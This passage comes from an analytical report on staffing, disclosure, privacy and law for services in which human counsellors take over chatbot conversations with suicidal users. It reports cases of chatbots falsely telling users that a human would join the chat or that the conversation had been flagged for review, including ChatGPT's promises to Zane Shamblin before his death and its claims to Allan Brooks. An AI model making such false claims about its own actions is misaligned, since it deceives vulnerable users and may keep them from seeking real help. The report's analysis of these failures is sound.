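*P* = *T* / (1 + *a* + *a*<sup>2</sup>/2! + … + *a*<sup>*N*−1</sup>/(*N*−1)! + *T*), where *T* = (*a*<sup>*N*</sup>/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *a*).

The terms before *T* represent the times when at least one operator is free, and *T* the times when all are busy. The mean wait is *P* × *h*/(*N* − *a*). The share of users who get an operator within *t* minutes is 1 − *P* × *e*<sup>−(*N*−*a*)*t*/*h*</sup>, with *h* also in minutes.

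With 13 operators, *T* is about 230 and the other terms add up to about 2,791, so *P* is 230/3,021, or 7.6%. The mean wait is 0.076 × 40/5, or about 0.6 minutes.

| Operators on duty | Users who wait | Mean wait, all users | Answered within a minute | Wait over ten minutes | Share of time each operator is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 65% | 26 minutes | 36% | 51% | 89% |
| 10 | 41% | 8 minutes | 61% | 25% | 80% |
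| 11 | 24% | 3.3 minutes | 77% | 12% | 73% |
| 12 | 14% | 1.4 minutes | 87% | 5% | 67% |
| 13 | 8% | 0.6 minutes | 93% | 2% | 62% |

Eight operators would match the workload exactly, but the queue would keep growing because operators who are idle during a quiet half hour can't save that time for the next busy one.

With 12 operators, one user in seven has to wait, for ten minutes on average. A thirteenth operator cuts the number of people who wait more than ten minutes from about 15 a day to six. Three quarters of the Innsbruck patients had gone from decision to attempt in ten minutes or less, so this reduction is a strong argument for the extra operator. The mean wait across all users falls by less than a minute because most users don't wait at all.

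### Why small services need more slack

Random swings in demand matter less in a large service, because one user's long conversation often coincides with another's short one. The swings grow roughly with the square root of the workload, so a service with 100 times the workload needs only about ten times as many spare operators.

Keeping one spare operator on duty day and night takes at least five people in practice. A week has 168 hours, which 4.2 people working 40 hours each could cover only if nobody was ever ill or on holiday. If each operator spends 30 hours a week on duty and the rest on training, supervision and leave, the number rises to 5.6.

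The next table shows how many operators a service needs to answer at least 93% of flags within a minute, again assuming 40 minutes per flag.

| Flags per hour | Average number busy | Operators on duty | Staff needed to cover the week | Flags per employee per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 17 | 12 |
| 12 | 8 | 13 | 73 | 28 |
| 120 | 80 | 94 | 527 | 38 |

The smallest service gets about 50 flags a week. A single operator would be busy only a fifth of the time, but one user in five would arrive during someone else's conversation and wait 50 minutes on average. To avoid this, the company would have to employ a dozen people who each handled about four flags a week. A small developer would do better to share operators with other companies or transfer flagged users to a crisis line.

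### A chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users

A very large chatbot, by contrast, needs little slack but has an enormous workload. If 1.2 billion people use it each week and OpenAI's 2025 estimate still holds, 0.15% of them, or 1.8 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. At 40 minutes each, they would need 1.2 million operator hours a week, or 40,000 operators if each handles conversations for 30 hours a week.

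This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The classifier catches every one of these users and raises no false alarms.
- Each user has one flagged conversation a week and stays for all of it.
- Each operator handles one user at a time.
- Flags arrive evenly through the day and week, and any operator can take any user.
- Operators are never idle during their 30 hours.

The last assumption matters least, because in a single pool of this size Erlang C adds less than 1% for idle time. The other assumptions can change the answer greatly.

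| Change to the calculation | Operators needed |
|---|---|
| None | 40,000 |
| Conversations last 30 minutes, like 988 chats | 30,000 |
| Conversations last 53 minutes, like 988 texts | 53,000 |
| 59% of flags are real; each false alarm takes 5 minutes | About 43,500 |
| 13% of flags are real; each false alarm takes 5 minutes | About 73,500 |
| 13% of flags are real; each false alarm takes 40 minutes | About 308,000 |
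| Only one in ten of the 1.8 million triggers a takeover | 4,000 |
| Only one in a hundred does | 400 |

The 13% and 59% come from the earlier worked example, before and after a second model checked the flags. If each false alarm takes five minutes, the second model would reduce the number of jobs to fill by about 30,000. A stricter trigger, such as a stated intention to act now, reduces it further, but only because operators never talk to most of the people OpenAI counts.

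The 988 crisis line received about 673,000 calls, texts and chats in September 2025. The 1.8 million flags a week would be more than 11 times that rate, although 988 serves one country and the chatbot serves many. Sam Dorison, whose company trains staff at the Veterans Crisis Line, says in Hepburn's *Can AI Train Crisis Counselors?* that the line has more than 1,200 responders. A chatbot company would need 40,000 operators, over 30 times as many, and they would cost $2.4 billion a year at an assumed $60,000 each.

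A takeover for everyone in OpenAI's 0.15% is therefore implausible, but 4,000 operators would be within reach of a very large company.

### Waits at 988

The model's predictions about waiting can be checked against data from crisis lines, although the users of those lines chose to contact a person. GAO examined 988's monthly figures from July 2022 to September 2025.

| | Calls | Texts | Web chats |
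|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts in September 2025 | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |
| Average conversation in September 2025 | 14 minutes | 53 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Range of monthly average waits | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |
| Answer rate | Rose from 83% to 90% | 82% to 100% | 70% to 99% |

Waits for calls barely changed, but waits for texts and chats sometimes grew many times longer. Text and chat waits were worst in June and July 2024, when advertising campaigns and technical improvements brought in many more people. Officials also blamed longer conversations for problems in the summer of 2025. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) describes a later GAO report that also found text and chat response times varied widely during fiscal 2025.

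The Erlang C formula predicts this sensitivity. With 13 operators and 40-minute conversations, the mean wait is 0.6 minutes at 12 flags an hour, 3.8 minutes at 15 and 28 minutes at 18. A 50% increase in flags would therefore make help arrive too late for many users. A chatbot company could cause such an increase itself by changing its classifier. Officials in some states also mentioned high-profile suicides as a cause of extra contacts. These would make flags arrive in clusters, which the formula doesn't account for.

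The 988 figures also understate the total wait, because timing starts only when the system routes someone to a crisis centre. By then, they have already chosen a service from a menu and, for web chats, answered a short survey.

### Users who leave the queue

Erlang C assumes that everyone waits until an operator is free. A later version, Erlang-A, assumes that each user will wait only so long. When people leave, the queue moves faster for everyone else. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites a heavily loaded call centre where the average wait fell from 8.8 seconds to 3.7 because just 3.1% of callers gave up. A crisis service could therefore report shorter waits because more people had given up.

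People who leave a queue may still need help. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) studies call centres for SNAP, the American food assistance programme, where an average of 54.5% of callers abandoned the queue. Applicants have to complete an interview, so they are very likely to call again, lengthening a later queue. Someone who leaves a suicide chat might not return, or might return in greater danger.

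According to 988 Lifeline's *Performance Metrics* (2024), 8% of web chatters in March 2024 left before anyone answered, and the average wait was 62 seconds. A standard way to estimate patience is to divide the share who leave by the average wait. This gives a leaving rate of about 7.7% a minute, which suggests that users would wait about 13 minutes on average before giving up. The estimate is rough because the average wait covers only answered chats.

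The figures for texts are harder to believe. Only 35 of 79,931 texters count as having abandoned the queue. Someone who stops looking at their phone sends no signal, so the system may have recorded many people as answered even though they had left before a counsellor wrote to them.

Customer service has the same problem. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) studied metadata from 17 companies and detailed records from one American telecommunications company. At the 17 companies, between 3% and 70% of customers might have left silently, but these figures are upper limits because they include customers who got their answer and wrote nothing more. At the telecommunications company, the researchers used conversation text to tell the two groups apart and estimated that 12.6% of all customers had left silently, or 71.3% of those who abandoned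 the queue.

These customers still took up staff time, because employees wrote to them and waited for replies. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that this cut the system's capacity by 15.3%. Waiting too long to close a silent chat wastes capacity, but closing it too early cuts off people who are still there (Castellanos, Daw and colleagues, 2024). The decision is harder for an operator who gets no answer from Ines than for a phone company's employee, because her silence may mean she has hurt herself. A takeover service could assign silent users to a colleague who keeps trying to reach them, which frees the first operator without closing the case. The service should also count a takeover as successful only if the user replies to the operator.

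In the telecommunications study, customers who wrote while they waited were willing to wait 2.83 times as long as those who didn't, and their conversations with staff were 13.2% shorter. The writing may not have caused all of the difference, because people with more pressing problems may have been more likely to write. Still, the study supports letting a restricted model reply to Ines while she waits.

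### Several conversations at once

A texting counsellor spends part of each conversation waiting for replies, and can help someone else during those pauses. GAO says some 988 counsellors handle more than one text or chat at a time, which can shorten the queue.

Giving each operator two users at once doesn't halve the number of operators needed, because each conversation takes longer. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020), a study of messages between a telecommunications company and its customers, notes that serving several people at once changes the pace of each conversation and therefore its length. If an operator takes 40 minutes with one user at a time but 55 minutes with each of two users at once, she finishes about 2.2 conversations an hour instead of 1.5, an increase of 45%.

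This makes replies slower. A two-minute gap may not matter to someone describing a bad week, but Ines could think the counsellor has left. Two users may also need an ambulance at the same time. An operator should therefore give full attention to a user in immediate danger, and take a second conversation only after the danger has eased.

Sonar, an American company, offers mental health support to school students by text. YPulse's *A human-AI texting service is attempting to fill the void* (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, says that AI suggests replies, which staff can edit or replace, and that Sonar monitors 15 to 25 chats at a time. It's unclear whether that figure is per person or for the whole team.

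According to the Journal's article, reposted on Point of View, six staff members monitored the chats in shifts between 8 a.m. and 2 a.m. Eastern time. If they each worked 40 hours a week and covered every day, about two would have been on duty on average. A team total of 15 to 25 chats would then mean roughly eight to 13 each. If each person instead handled 20, and every student wrote once every two minutes, a reply would have to go out every six seconds, leaving time to approve the AI's suggestion but little time to think about it.

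Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) rates Sonar's overall risk as minimal, the best rating of the three services it lists. Prothero's *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (2026) reports that by then students were texting with human coaches, while the AI supplied background, suggested replies, flagged concerns and helped with triage. Common Sense Media's assessment also warned that coaches might rely too heavily on the AI (automation bias), especially without proper training.

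The rating is good evidence for having people in the conversation from the start. It only weakly supports the idea that one person can safely manage 20 crises, because testers rated the service as a whole and most students presumably write about less serious problems. One student told the Journal that she used Sonar's service to go over the same situation repeatedly without annoying her friends.

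### Priority by risk and shared pools

A service with too few operators can take the most urgent users first. Suppose ten operators handle the 12 flags an hour, and a quarter of the flags are urgent. Under the same assumptions, urgent users would wait about two minutes on average, compared with eight minutes if everyone queued in order. The others would wait about ten minutes, because prioritizing urgent users doesn't add any operator time.

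The benefit depends on sorting people correctly, and models are worse at grading severity than at recognising danger. A user who hints at suicide might wait behind one who talks about it openly but has no plan for tonight. The service should keep checking the messages of people in the queue and move them up if the danger grows.

Screening questions can lead some users to leave before they get help. 988's web chat begins with a survey that asks, among other things, whether the person is having thoughts of suicide. When the administrators shortened it, more people stayed long enough to reach a crisis centre.

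Sharing operators between services shortens waits without moving anyone back in the queue. The 988 Lifeline does this by sending texts and chats to national backup centres after about five minutes without an answer. In September 2025, the median state answered about 60% of its texts and 55% of its chats locally, and the rest would have depended on the backup centres.

But a backup fails if it is busy at the same time as everyone else. In the worst month, people whose texts went to the national centres waited an average of 21 minutes and 24 seconds, including the time before the transfer. National counsellors also know less about local services. Several chatbot companies could share a pool of operators in the same way, and each would need fewer spare operators, but they would have to agree on training, privacy rules and who was responsible for a mistake.

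### AI-drafted replies

Operators can also save time by letting an AI system draft their messages. The best evidence comes from the WhatsApp crisis line in India mentioned earlier. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* followed its counsellors between March and October 2025 as they used an AI "copilot" that drafted messages on request.

The researchers interviewed 20 counsellors, watched eight at work, surveyed 56 who had used the copilot for at least a month and analysed how counsellors edited the drafts. Of the survey respondents, 98.2% found the copilot helpful, 80.4% said it made them more efficient and 78.6% said it reduced their stress. Some said they could manage more simultaneous conversations. The survey figures are probably too favourable, because people who disliked the copilot may have stopped using it before the survey.

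Counsellors substantially edited 27,778 of the AI copilot's drafts, and their changes suggest what it did badly. They removed a question in 55% of these edits and an expression of empathy in 33.5%, and added empathy in only 7.5%. Several complained that the copilot offered solutions before the person had time to talk. Ines might react badly if the first message from a supposed human contained an exercise or a string of questions.

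The copilot's value in suicidal crises was less clear. In open-ended answers, 19.6% named suicide and self-harm as the cases where it helped most, and 14.3% as the cases where it helped least. Among counsellors with under six months' experience, 45% thought it helped keep clients safe, compared with at least 75% in each more experienced group. One newcomer said that in high-risk cases she could write a better response herself than she would get by waiting for the copilot. A drafting tool may therefore be least useful to the many new recruits a takeover service would need.

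In the survey, 16.1% of counsellors mentioned clients asking whether they were talking to an AI, and some counsellors used the copilot less afterwards. But clients at the same line also suspected AI in 1.5% of conversations where counsellors had used none. Fluent, immediate replies could make that suspicion much stronger for a user who has just watched a counsellor replace a chatbot.

The study did not measure how many minutes the copilot saved or whether clients were better off. If the copilot cut handling time from 40 minutes to 35, a service with 12 flags an hour could meet the same target with 12 operators instead of 13. The service would have to weigh that modest saving against counsellors' worry that they were losing skills they would need whenever the copilot failed.

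### Nights, languages and licences

The global total of operators is split across many smaller queues, because each user needs someone who is awake, speaks their language and has permission to help them.

Night cover is expensive because the number of operators needed falls more slowly than the number of flags. If the 12 flags an hour fell to three overnight, the service would still need five people on duty to answer 93% within a minute. Some states have no local 988 text or chat service at night and depend on the national backup. Hepburn's interview describes a youth line in Oregon where teenagers answer after school and at weekends, and adults cover school hours and nights. A company could employ people in other time zones, but they might not know which services were open near Ines.

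Dividing operators by language has the same effect all day. Suppose the 12 flags were split equally among four languages, and each operator spoke only one. The service would need five operators for each language, or 20 in total, to match a single pool of 13.

988's Spanish service is about the size of one of those small pools, with 965 texts and 1,431 chats in September 2025, or just over three an hour. The national backup works only in English, so Spanish speakers must wait for a Spanish-speaking counsellor. Waits rose when the centre that supplied the largest share of the Spanish text and chat staff withdrew in July 2025 and another centre cut its hours. By September, counsellors were answering only about 76% of Spanish chats.

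Translation software could let operators help users whose language they don't speak, and the Indian copilot could already draft English replies to messages in Hindi. But a translation that turned "I took them" into "I take them" could hide an overdose. For a user in immediate danger, an operator should rely on translation only if no operator who speaks the user's language is available.

Licensing can divide the staff further. American states license therapists separately, and a therapist usually needs authorisation from the state where the patient is. If the 12 flags came evenly from 50 states and each clinician could work in only one state, the service would need two clinicians on duty in every state, or 100 in total. Hiring clinicians licensed in several states would reduce that number.

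Crisis lines avoid much of this problem by using trained counsellors who do not need to be licensed therapists, and some use volunteers. The Indian line's counsellors include psychology students. A chatbot company could hire similar counsellors and have a smaller group of clinicians supervise them. It would then need to limit the counsellors to crisis support and could no longer claim that a licensed professional had assessed every user.

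### Strain on operators

Recruiting operators may be harder than paying for them. Officials in five of the 11 states and territories that GAO interviewed said crisis centres struggled to find and keep staff. They cited stressful work, uncompetitive pay and round-the-clock hours. In one state, high turnover combined with slow recruitment and training was a key reason for delays. Some counsellors also face abuse, including from a few people who call hundreds of times a week.

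New operators need practice before they meet a user in danger. Trainees at the Veterans Crisis Line complete about 16 simulated conversations, according to Dorison, who sells the simulation software. He says that at one 988 centre, people who completed eight or more simulations were 18% more effective at completing risk assessments. If a quarter of a company's 40,000 operators left each year, it would have to train 10,000 replacements a year to maintain its staff.

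The work could also be harder than on an ordinary crisis line. 988 takes contacts from anyone in emotional distress, so a counsellor's shift includes people who are lonely or worried about a friend. An operator who received only critical flags might go from one person close to suicide to another, with mostly false alarms in between. One of the Indian counsellors called suicide cases "extremely emotionally exhausting" and had to pause when talking about them in the interview.

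Spare capacity also gives operators time to recover between conversations. With nine operators on duty, each is busy 89% of the time and has almost no chance to recover. With 13, each is busy 62% of the time, but the free minutes come at random and may not follow the worst conversation. A service could instead guarantee every operator 20 minutes away from the queue after each flag. To keep answering 93% of users within a minute, it would then need 18 operators on duty instead of 13.

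## What the user should see during the change

Ines can't see who is typing, so she depends on the service to tell her whether a model or a person wrote the last message, and whether anyone else has read the chat. When she opens her account, the service has to start deciding what to tell her.

### The notice at sign-up

A service that may bring a human operator into a chat can ask new users for permission or just inform them. Asking early lets people decide while they are calm. Neville (2025) warns in *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, an essay on AI in crisis counselling, that people in crisis may be unable to read or fully understand terms of service. But few people expect to become suicidal, and someone who refuses at sign-up might want a counsellor months later. Informing everyone avoids that problem, but it leaves anyone who would hate to have a stranger join the chat with no option except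 another chatbot.

It would be fairer to let users choose in their settings whether an operator joins immediately, asks first, or never joins. Most people would probably keep the default, and "ask first" seems the best default because the user would then only have to answer a question if the alarm was false.

The notice also needs its own screen. Calls from clinicians surprised Sona's users even though the app had warned them. Glasner and colleagues quote one user who had assumed the service would be "100% ChatGPT" and would only give out a number to call.

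> *Illustrative wording:* You are talking to an AI. If you write that you or someone else may be in serious danger, a trained counsellor may read the conversation and offer to join it. Do you want them to ask you first? If you don't reply, they may still send you one message.

The best experiment on such notices comes from customer service. For *More Than a Bot?* (2023), Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues worked with a telecommunications company whose website had a chatbot called Lisa. If Lisa's software recognised a customer's request with confidence above 0.95, it sent a standard reply. Otherwise an employee approved the software's suggestion, edited it or wrote a new answer. Before the experiment, the chatbot gave customers no sign that employees were involved.

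Over two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four versions of the chat. To check that people noticed the differences, they showed 120 others a video of one version and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed a human had taken part.

| Version | What the welcome message added | What customers saw when an employee stepped in | Belief that a human took part |
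|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Nothing | Lisa was looking for an answer | 1.46 |
| Notice at the start | A human colleague would answer if Lisa could not | Lisa was looking for an answer | 3.76 |
| Notice at the change | Nothing | Lisa was passing the question to a human colleague | 6.17 |
| Both notices | A human colleague would answer if Lisa could not | Lisa was passing the question to a human colleague | 6.06 |

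The notice at the start left viewers unsure, and their answers varied widely. Ines might have read hers months ago. A service therefore can't rely on the sign-up screen and needs to show her a second notice when a person takes over.

Customers who knew about the employees wrote to Lisa more as they would to a person, in longer and more natural sentences. In a second, online experiment, Gnewuch and colleagues traced this to a wish to make a good impression. These messages also gave employees more work, because the software could handle fewer of them and passed more on. This effect may be smaller now, since current models handle long sentences much better than a 2019 chatbot that matched messages to a list of requests.

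The wish to make a good impression is more worrying in a crisis. Ines might write fuller messages to a counsellor, but she might also play down how bad things are. The telecom experiment can't show which she would do. Its customers risked little if an employee read about their phone bill, and those who gave up could try again the next day, whereas Ines may fear that the counsellor will send the police.

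### Whether the notice makes people hide suicidal thoughts

If people stop confiding in a chatbot once they know staff may read their messages, a takeover service could lose the users who most need it. No published study seems to have tested this directly.

Some indirect evidence suggests the worry is reasonable. The newsletter uxpsychology cites research in which people preferred to discuss negative experiences and embarrassing medical symptoms with robots. A 2018 study by Følstad and colleagues, which Gnewuch and colleagues review, found that people worried less about asking a customer service chatbot naive questions because they did not feel judged. But these people were comparing a machine with a human rather than writing to a machine that a human might check.

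Sona's results are more encouraging. Everyone in that trial learned before the first questionnaire that a worrying answer could lead to a call, yet 13% of the first group and 20.5% of the second reported thoughts of death or self-harm. Glasner and colleagues consider these rates broadly consistent with the 9% to 15% reported in general outpatient mental health care. However, the trial had no group without a warning, the second group had more symptoms to begin with, and a direct question may draw out people who would never raise the subject themselves.

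The notice may even attract some users. One person Sona's clinicians had contacted found it reassuring that there was a human "on the other side", and thought this set the app apart from other therapy chatbots. Another expected people to look for such a feature. Both had responded to the clinicians, so they were probably more open to human contact than most.

How much deterrence a service can accept depends on how much better an operator is than the model. Suppose the model alone helps a share *m* of the people who disclose suicidal thoughts, and a service with operators helps a larger share, *k*. The notice deters a share *d* from disclosing, and those people get no help. The service with operators then helps more people overall only if

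*d* < 1 − *m*/*k*.

If the model helps 20% of users and operators raise this to 30%, takeover helps more people overall as long as the notice deters fewer than a third of users. If operators raise it only to 22%, the limit is 9%. Deterrence therefore becomes a stronger argument against takeover as models improve. These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured how many users the model helps, how many operators help, or how many the notice deters.

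A large company could estimate *d* by randomly showing new users different sign-up notices and comparing how many later disclose suicidal thoughts. At OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15%, it would need about a million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of one tenth in that rate. ChatGPT has enough users for this test, unlike a small mental health app. The company would have to examine any drop closely, since some of it might come from novelists moving their drafts elsewhere rather than from users withholding their own suicidal thoughts.

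### The notice when the flag fires

When Ines writes that she will end her life tonight, the service can ask whether she wants a counsellor, or announce that one is joining and let her refuse. An announcement spares her a decision but may feel like an ambush. Asking respects the "ask first" setting she chose, but she may not answer, and her silence could mean that she is thinking or that she has hurt herself. A workable rule is to ask, wait perhaps 30 seconds, and then let the operator send one message if she hasn't replied. The service has to explain this rule at sign-up, because otherwise the "ask first" label would mislead users.

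The service should probably offer a counsellor early. Gnewuch and colleagues describe an online experiment by Huang and Dootson (2022) on customers faced with a chatbot that failed. The customers became more aggressive if the company offered an employee after the failure instead of before it. The scenario was imagined, but someone who has spent twenty minutes with an unhelpful model might well be less willing to try a counsellor.

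The hardest part of the notice to word is what it says about the emergency services. Some people will refuse the counsellor if the notice mentions them. More may accept if it doesn't, but some of those will feel tricked when an ambulance arrives. Many of the Koko users who were reluctant to use a crisis service in 2017 did not want anyone to call the police, so such users will wonder about this even if the notice doesn't mention it. A short, accurate sentence seems better than letting them guess. The notice should also give the novelist an easy way to decline the counsellor.

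The message could read, "What you wrote sounds serious. A counsellor is on duty and could join you here. They would see this conversation. They would call the emergency services only if they believed someone's life was in immediate danger. Would you like them to join? If you're writing a story, you can say so."

The service should show this notice only after its software has confirmed that a counsellor is available.

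### A promise with nobody behind it

ChatGPT repeatedly promised Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas, that a person would take over the chat when none was coming. *You’re not rushing. You’re just ready*, by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera for CNN, reports on his chats and his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI. In early July 2025, after he wrote about not wanting to exist, ChatGPT replied, "i’m letting a human take over from here", and described this human as trained for such moments. When Shamblin asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT said that it could not, and that the message appeared automatically "when stuff gets real heavy". According to the parents' *Amended Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT then encouraged him to keep talking to it.

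Shamblin died by suicide on 25 July, at the end of a conversation with ChatGPT of more than four hours. Kuznia and colleagues read the transcript and found that the chatbot had mostly affirmed his plans. Near the end, it again promised that a human would join. In the *Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers count five such messages in the last 17 minutes, only one of which mentioned the 988 crisis line. Nobody joined the chat, and ChatGPT's final message was a farewell.

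The family's lawyers argue that ChatGPT caused his death, which is for a court to decide. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the family, lists the case as part of a coordinated proceeding in California on its page *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. ChatGPT's false promise is easier to establish than the cause of death, because both CNN and the lawyers quote what ChatGPT wrote.

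A chatbot that invents a counsellor not only leaves the user without help, as one that fails to mention a helpline does, but also gives the user a reason not to look for it. If Ines thinks someone is about to write, she may wait instead of calling her sister. We can't know whether Shamblin waited for anyone, but after the exchange in July he had good reason not to believe the message.

That loss of belief is a second harm. If a company later hires real counsellors and announces them in similar words, users who have seen a false announcement may ignore the true one.

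Allan Brooks's case was similar to Shamblin's. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks, a Canadian, that he had made mathematical breakthroughs. When he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, it assured him that the company's safety teams would "review this session manually", according to Futurism. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full chats and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely claimed to have flagged the conversation (Fortune, 2025). ChatGPT could not start a human review, and Adler wants companies to stop misleading users about what their chatbots can do, according to another Futurism article.

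OpenAI told CNN that Shamblin's death was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that it was reviewing the lawsuit. It said an early October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model had improved how the model recognises distress, calms conversations and guides people towards real-world support. It did not mention the takeover message. OpenAI had also widened access to helplines and begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models, but neither change would necessarily stop a model from falsely claiming that a human was taking over.

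The right fix depends on whether the message was fixed text or written by the model. The lawyers call it a pop-up, and ChatGPT's output described it as automatic. But the July message addressed Shamblin by name and partly copied his lower-case style, which suggests that the model may have written it. A company can quickly delete a fixed message, but if the model wrote it, the company has to train the model not to make such claims, then run scripted crisis conversations and count how often its replies promise that a person will step in.

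It is safer for the notice to come from the software that records when an operator claims the chat, not from the model. The notice should appear in a part of the screen where the model can't write. A second program can check the model's replies and block any statement that a human is reading or about to join.

Shamblin's parents are asking the court to make OpenAI end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide or self-harm, report suicidal thoughts to emergency contacts, and add safety warnings to its marketing. They are not asking for live takeovers. After five promises of a human, they might understandably prefer measures that don't depend on one arriving.

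### The wait

Once Ines has accepted a counsellor, the service can tell her how long she will wait or give no estimate. One of Sona's interviewees suggested giving an expected waiting time so that contact would surprise people less. An estimate also helps her decide whether to wait or call a crisis line. No published experiment seems to have compared waiting messages in a crisis, so the main argument against an estimate is the practical risk that it may be wrong.

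How often a fixed wait estimate is wrong depends on staffing. In the earlier example of 12 flags an hour, suppose a free operator needs 70 seconds to get a first message to the user. "Within two minutes" would then be true for about 93% of users with 13 operators on duty, but for only 36% with nine. A fixed estimate that is accurate on a quiet day could therefore mislead most users on a busy night. The service should calculate the estimate from the current queue, or give no number if it can't do that reliably.

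The service should also correct a wait estimate before the time runs out. If a user has been told two minutes and sees "still connecting you" after they have passed, she won't trust the next message. If the service tells her about the delay after 90 seconds and offers a crisis line, she can still choose whether to wait or contact the line.

> *(Illustrative wording)* A counsellor is reading your conversation now and should write within about two minutes. Until then, an AI is answering you. You can leave at any time, and if you do, the counsellor will leave you a message here. The helpline below is open now.

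The third sentence is necessary because a restricted model may keep replying during the wait, and Ines might mistake its next message for the counsellor's first. If the service would contact her sister when Ines left, the last sentence would also have to include that.

### The operator's arrival

An operator who continued in the model's name and style would be getting Ines to confide under a false identity. She chose a machine partly because she had told nobody. The most serious argument for hiding the change is that a visible one might remind her that she had not wanted to talk to a person, and she might stop confiding, but this argument only works as long as she doesn't find out.

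Users have objected to hidden changes with far lower stakes. When OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to another model in September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many subscribers were unhappy, and Techedt (2025) compares their view of the feature to being made to watch television with parental controls permanently on. They disliked losing control as well as the lack of an announcement, so a notice alone might not have satisfied them. An unannounced switch to a human would be a much bigger surprise than a switch between models.

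Companies sometimes have a commercial reason to hide who is speaking, but it hardly applies when a person takes over from a chatbot. uxpsychology describes a field experiment by Luo and colleagues in which chatbots sold as well as human agents only while customers did not know they were chatbots. People generally see humans as warmer and more competent than chatbots, according to research reviewed by Gnewuch and colleagues, so announcing a person is more likely to raise expectations than to lower them.

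The screen should make the change obvious to someone who is crying and reading quickly. It could show a line across the chat, a new name and a different colour for the operator's messages. A written message is weak proof that the operator is human, because a model can also write "I'm a real person". If Ines has doubts, a short voice call might be more convincing, though she should be free to decline it.

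The operator also needs a name. A full name makes the operator easier to hold responsible, but some crisis counsellors already face abuse, and a user in distress could search for the operator online. An anonymous label such as "Support Agent 14" protects the employee but sounds like another bot. A first name, a job title and the employer's name are probably enough for Ines, provided the company can identify the operator later. Operators who fear harassment could use a working name. The job title must be accurate, since "counsellor" and "psychologist" lead people to expect different training.

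> *Illustrative wording:* Hi Ines, I'm Dana. I'm a person, a crisis counsellor with this service, and I've taken over from the AI. I've read what you wrote tonight about ending your life. Are you safe right now?

This message has 35 words, slightly fewer than in the slow case of the time budget. Typing it all would take nearly a minute, so the software can prepare the introduction and Dana can add the sentence about what Ines wrote. She should write that sentence herself so that the claim to have read the conversation is true.

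### When a person sends words that a machine wrote

A machine promised Shamblin a human helper. Koko, the peer-support service whose trial of crisis referrals appears earlier, drew criticism in 2023 for using GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to rewrite messages to people seeking help, who had not given informed consent. Neville recalls the public outcry that followed. Koko's helpers were real people, but some of the words that seemed to come from them had come from the model.

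The rewriting was meant to make the replies more empathetic, and a reader might well have preferred the rewritten version. Neville argues that such rewriting can communicate the opposite of empathy and leave people feeling violated. A kind message has value partly because another person took the trouble to write it. Someone who learns that a model wrote it may also start to doubt the messages that a person wrote.

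In an Australian survey that Neville cites, the public and people who had used Lifeline, a large crisis service, overwhelmingly preferred a real person to an automated system. About half expected to be more reluctant to contact the service if it used automation. Ines prefers the automated system, at least at first. In both cases, people choose whom to talk to and expect the service to respect their choice.

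An operator who uses AI drafts in a takeover faces a dilemma that researchers have described for AI in general. Disclosing the AI can reduce trust, but people may react worse if they find out later. Counsellors may also use AI without their employer's knowledge. One Crisis Text Line volunteer told Neville about asking ChatGPT for advice, picking a point or two and adding an idea of their own. If that happened in a takeover, it would be misleading to tell the user only that they were talking to "a person". Another volunteer pasted excerpts of real conversations into ChatGPT, which in a takeover would send the user's words to another company.

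The simplest policy is for operators to write without AI until the immediate danger has passed. In the staffing example, AI drafting saved only one operator in 13, and being able to tell Ines truthfully that Dana writes her own messages is worth more than that. If a company uses drafts, Dana can explain that she sometimes gets suggestions from an AI and decides herself what to send. Trans Lifeline, by contrast, promises that its support is always human-led and that machine learning does not shape it.

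### What the law requires when the speaker changes

Lawmakers have mostly worried about machines that pass for people, and none of the following provisions is aimed at a person who replaces a machine. Gnewuch and colleagues mention California's 2018 bot law and European ethics guidelines, which press companies to reveal that their chatbots are not human. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. China's draft rules contained a similar duty.

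*Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* cites the European Commission for the view that users have a right to know who or what they are interacting with. This broader principle would cover both directions. It would require the words "You are talking to an AI" to disappear from Ines's screen when Dana starts writing and reappear when the model resumes. A permanent label at the top of the chat usually satisfies the AI rules, but it would be false during a takeover.

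Privacy law matters more for the operator's access to the chat. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must tell people why it uses their data and which outside parties receive it. Messages about suicidal thoughts are likely to count as health data, which a company may use only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent. It may also use health data to protect a person's vital interests, but only if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Ines is still typing, so a court might decide that the service could have asked her. A European service would have a stronger legal basis if users had clearly consented at sign-up, which is another reason to ask then. In the United States, the main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies mostly to health care providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, so it may not cover a general-purpose chatbot.

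A service can lose its users' trust even if it uses the record lawfully. Crisis Text Line shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, a company it had created to develop customer service software, and hoped to fund its work from the profits. It ended the arrangement after press reports in 2022 and criticism from the Electronic Privacy Information Center. A chatbot developer has a more obvious use for such transcripts, because it trains models on conversations. It should tell users before a crisis whether it will train on their exchange with the operator, and saying that it won't would deter the fewest people.

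### Refusal, return and close

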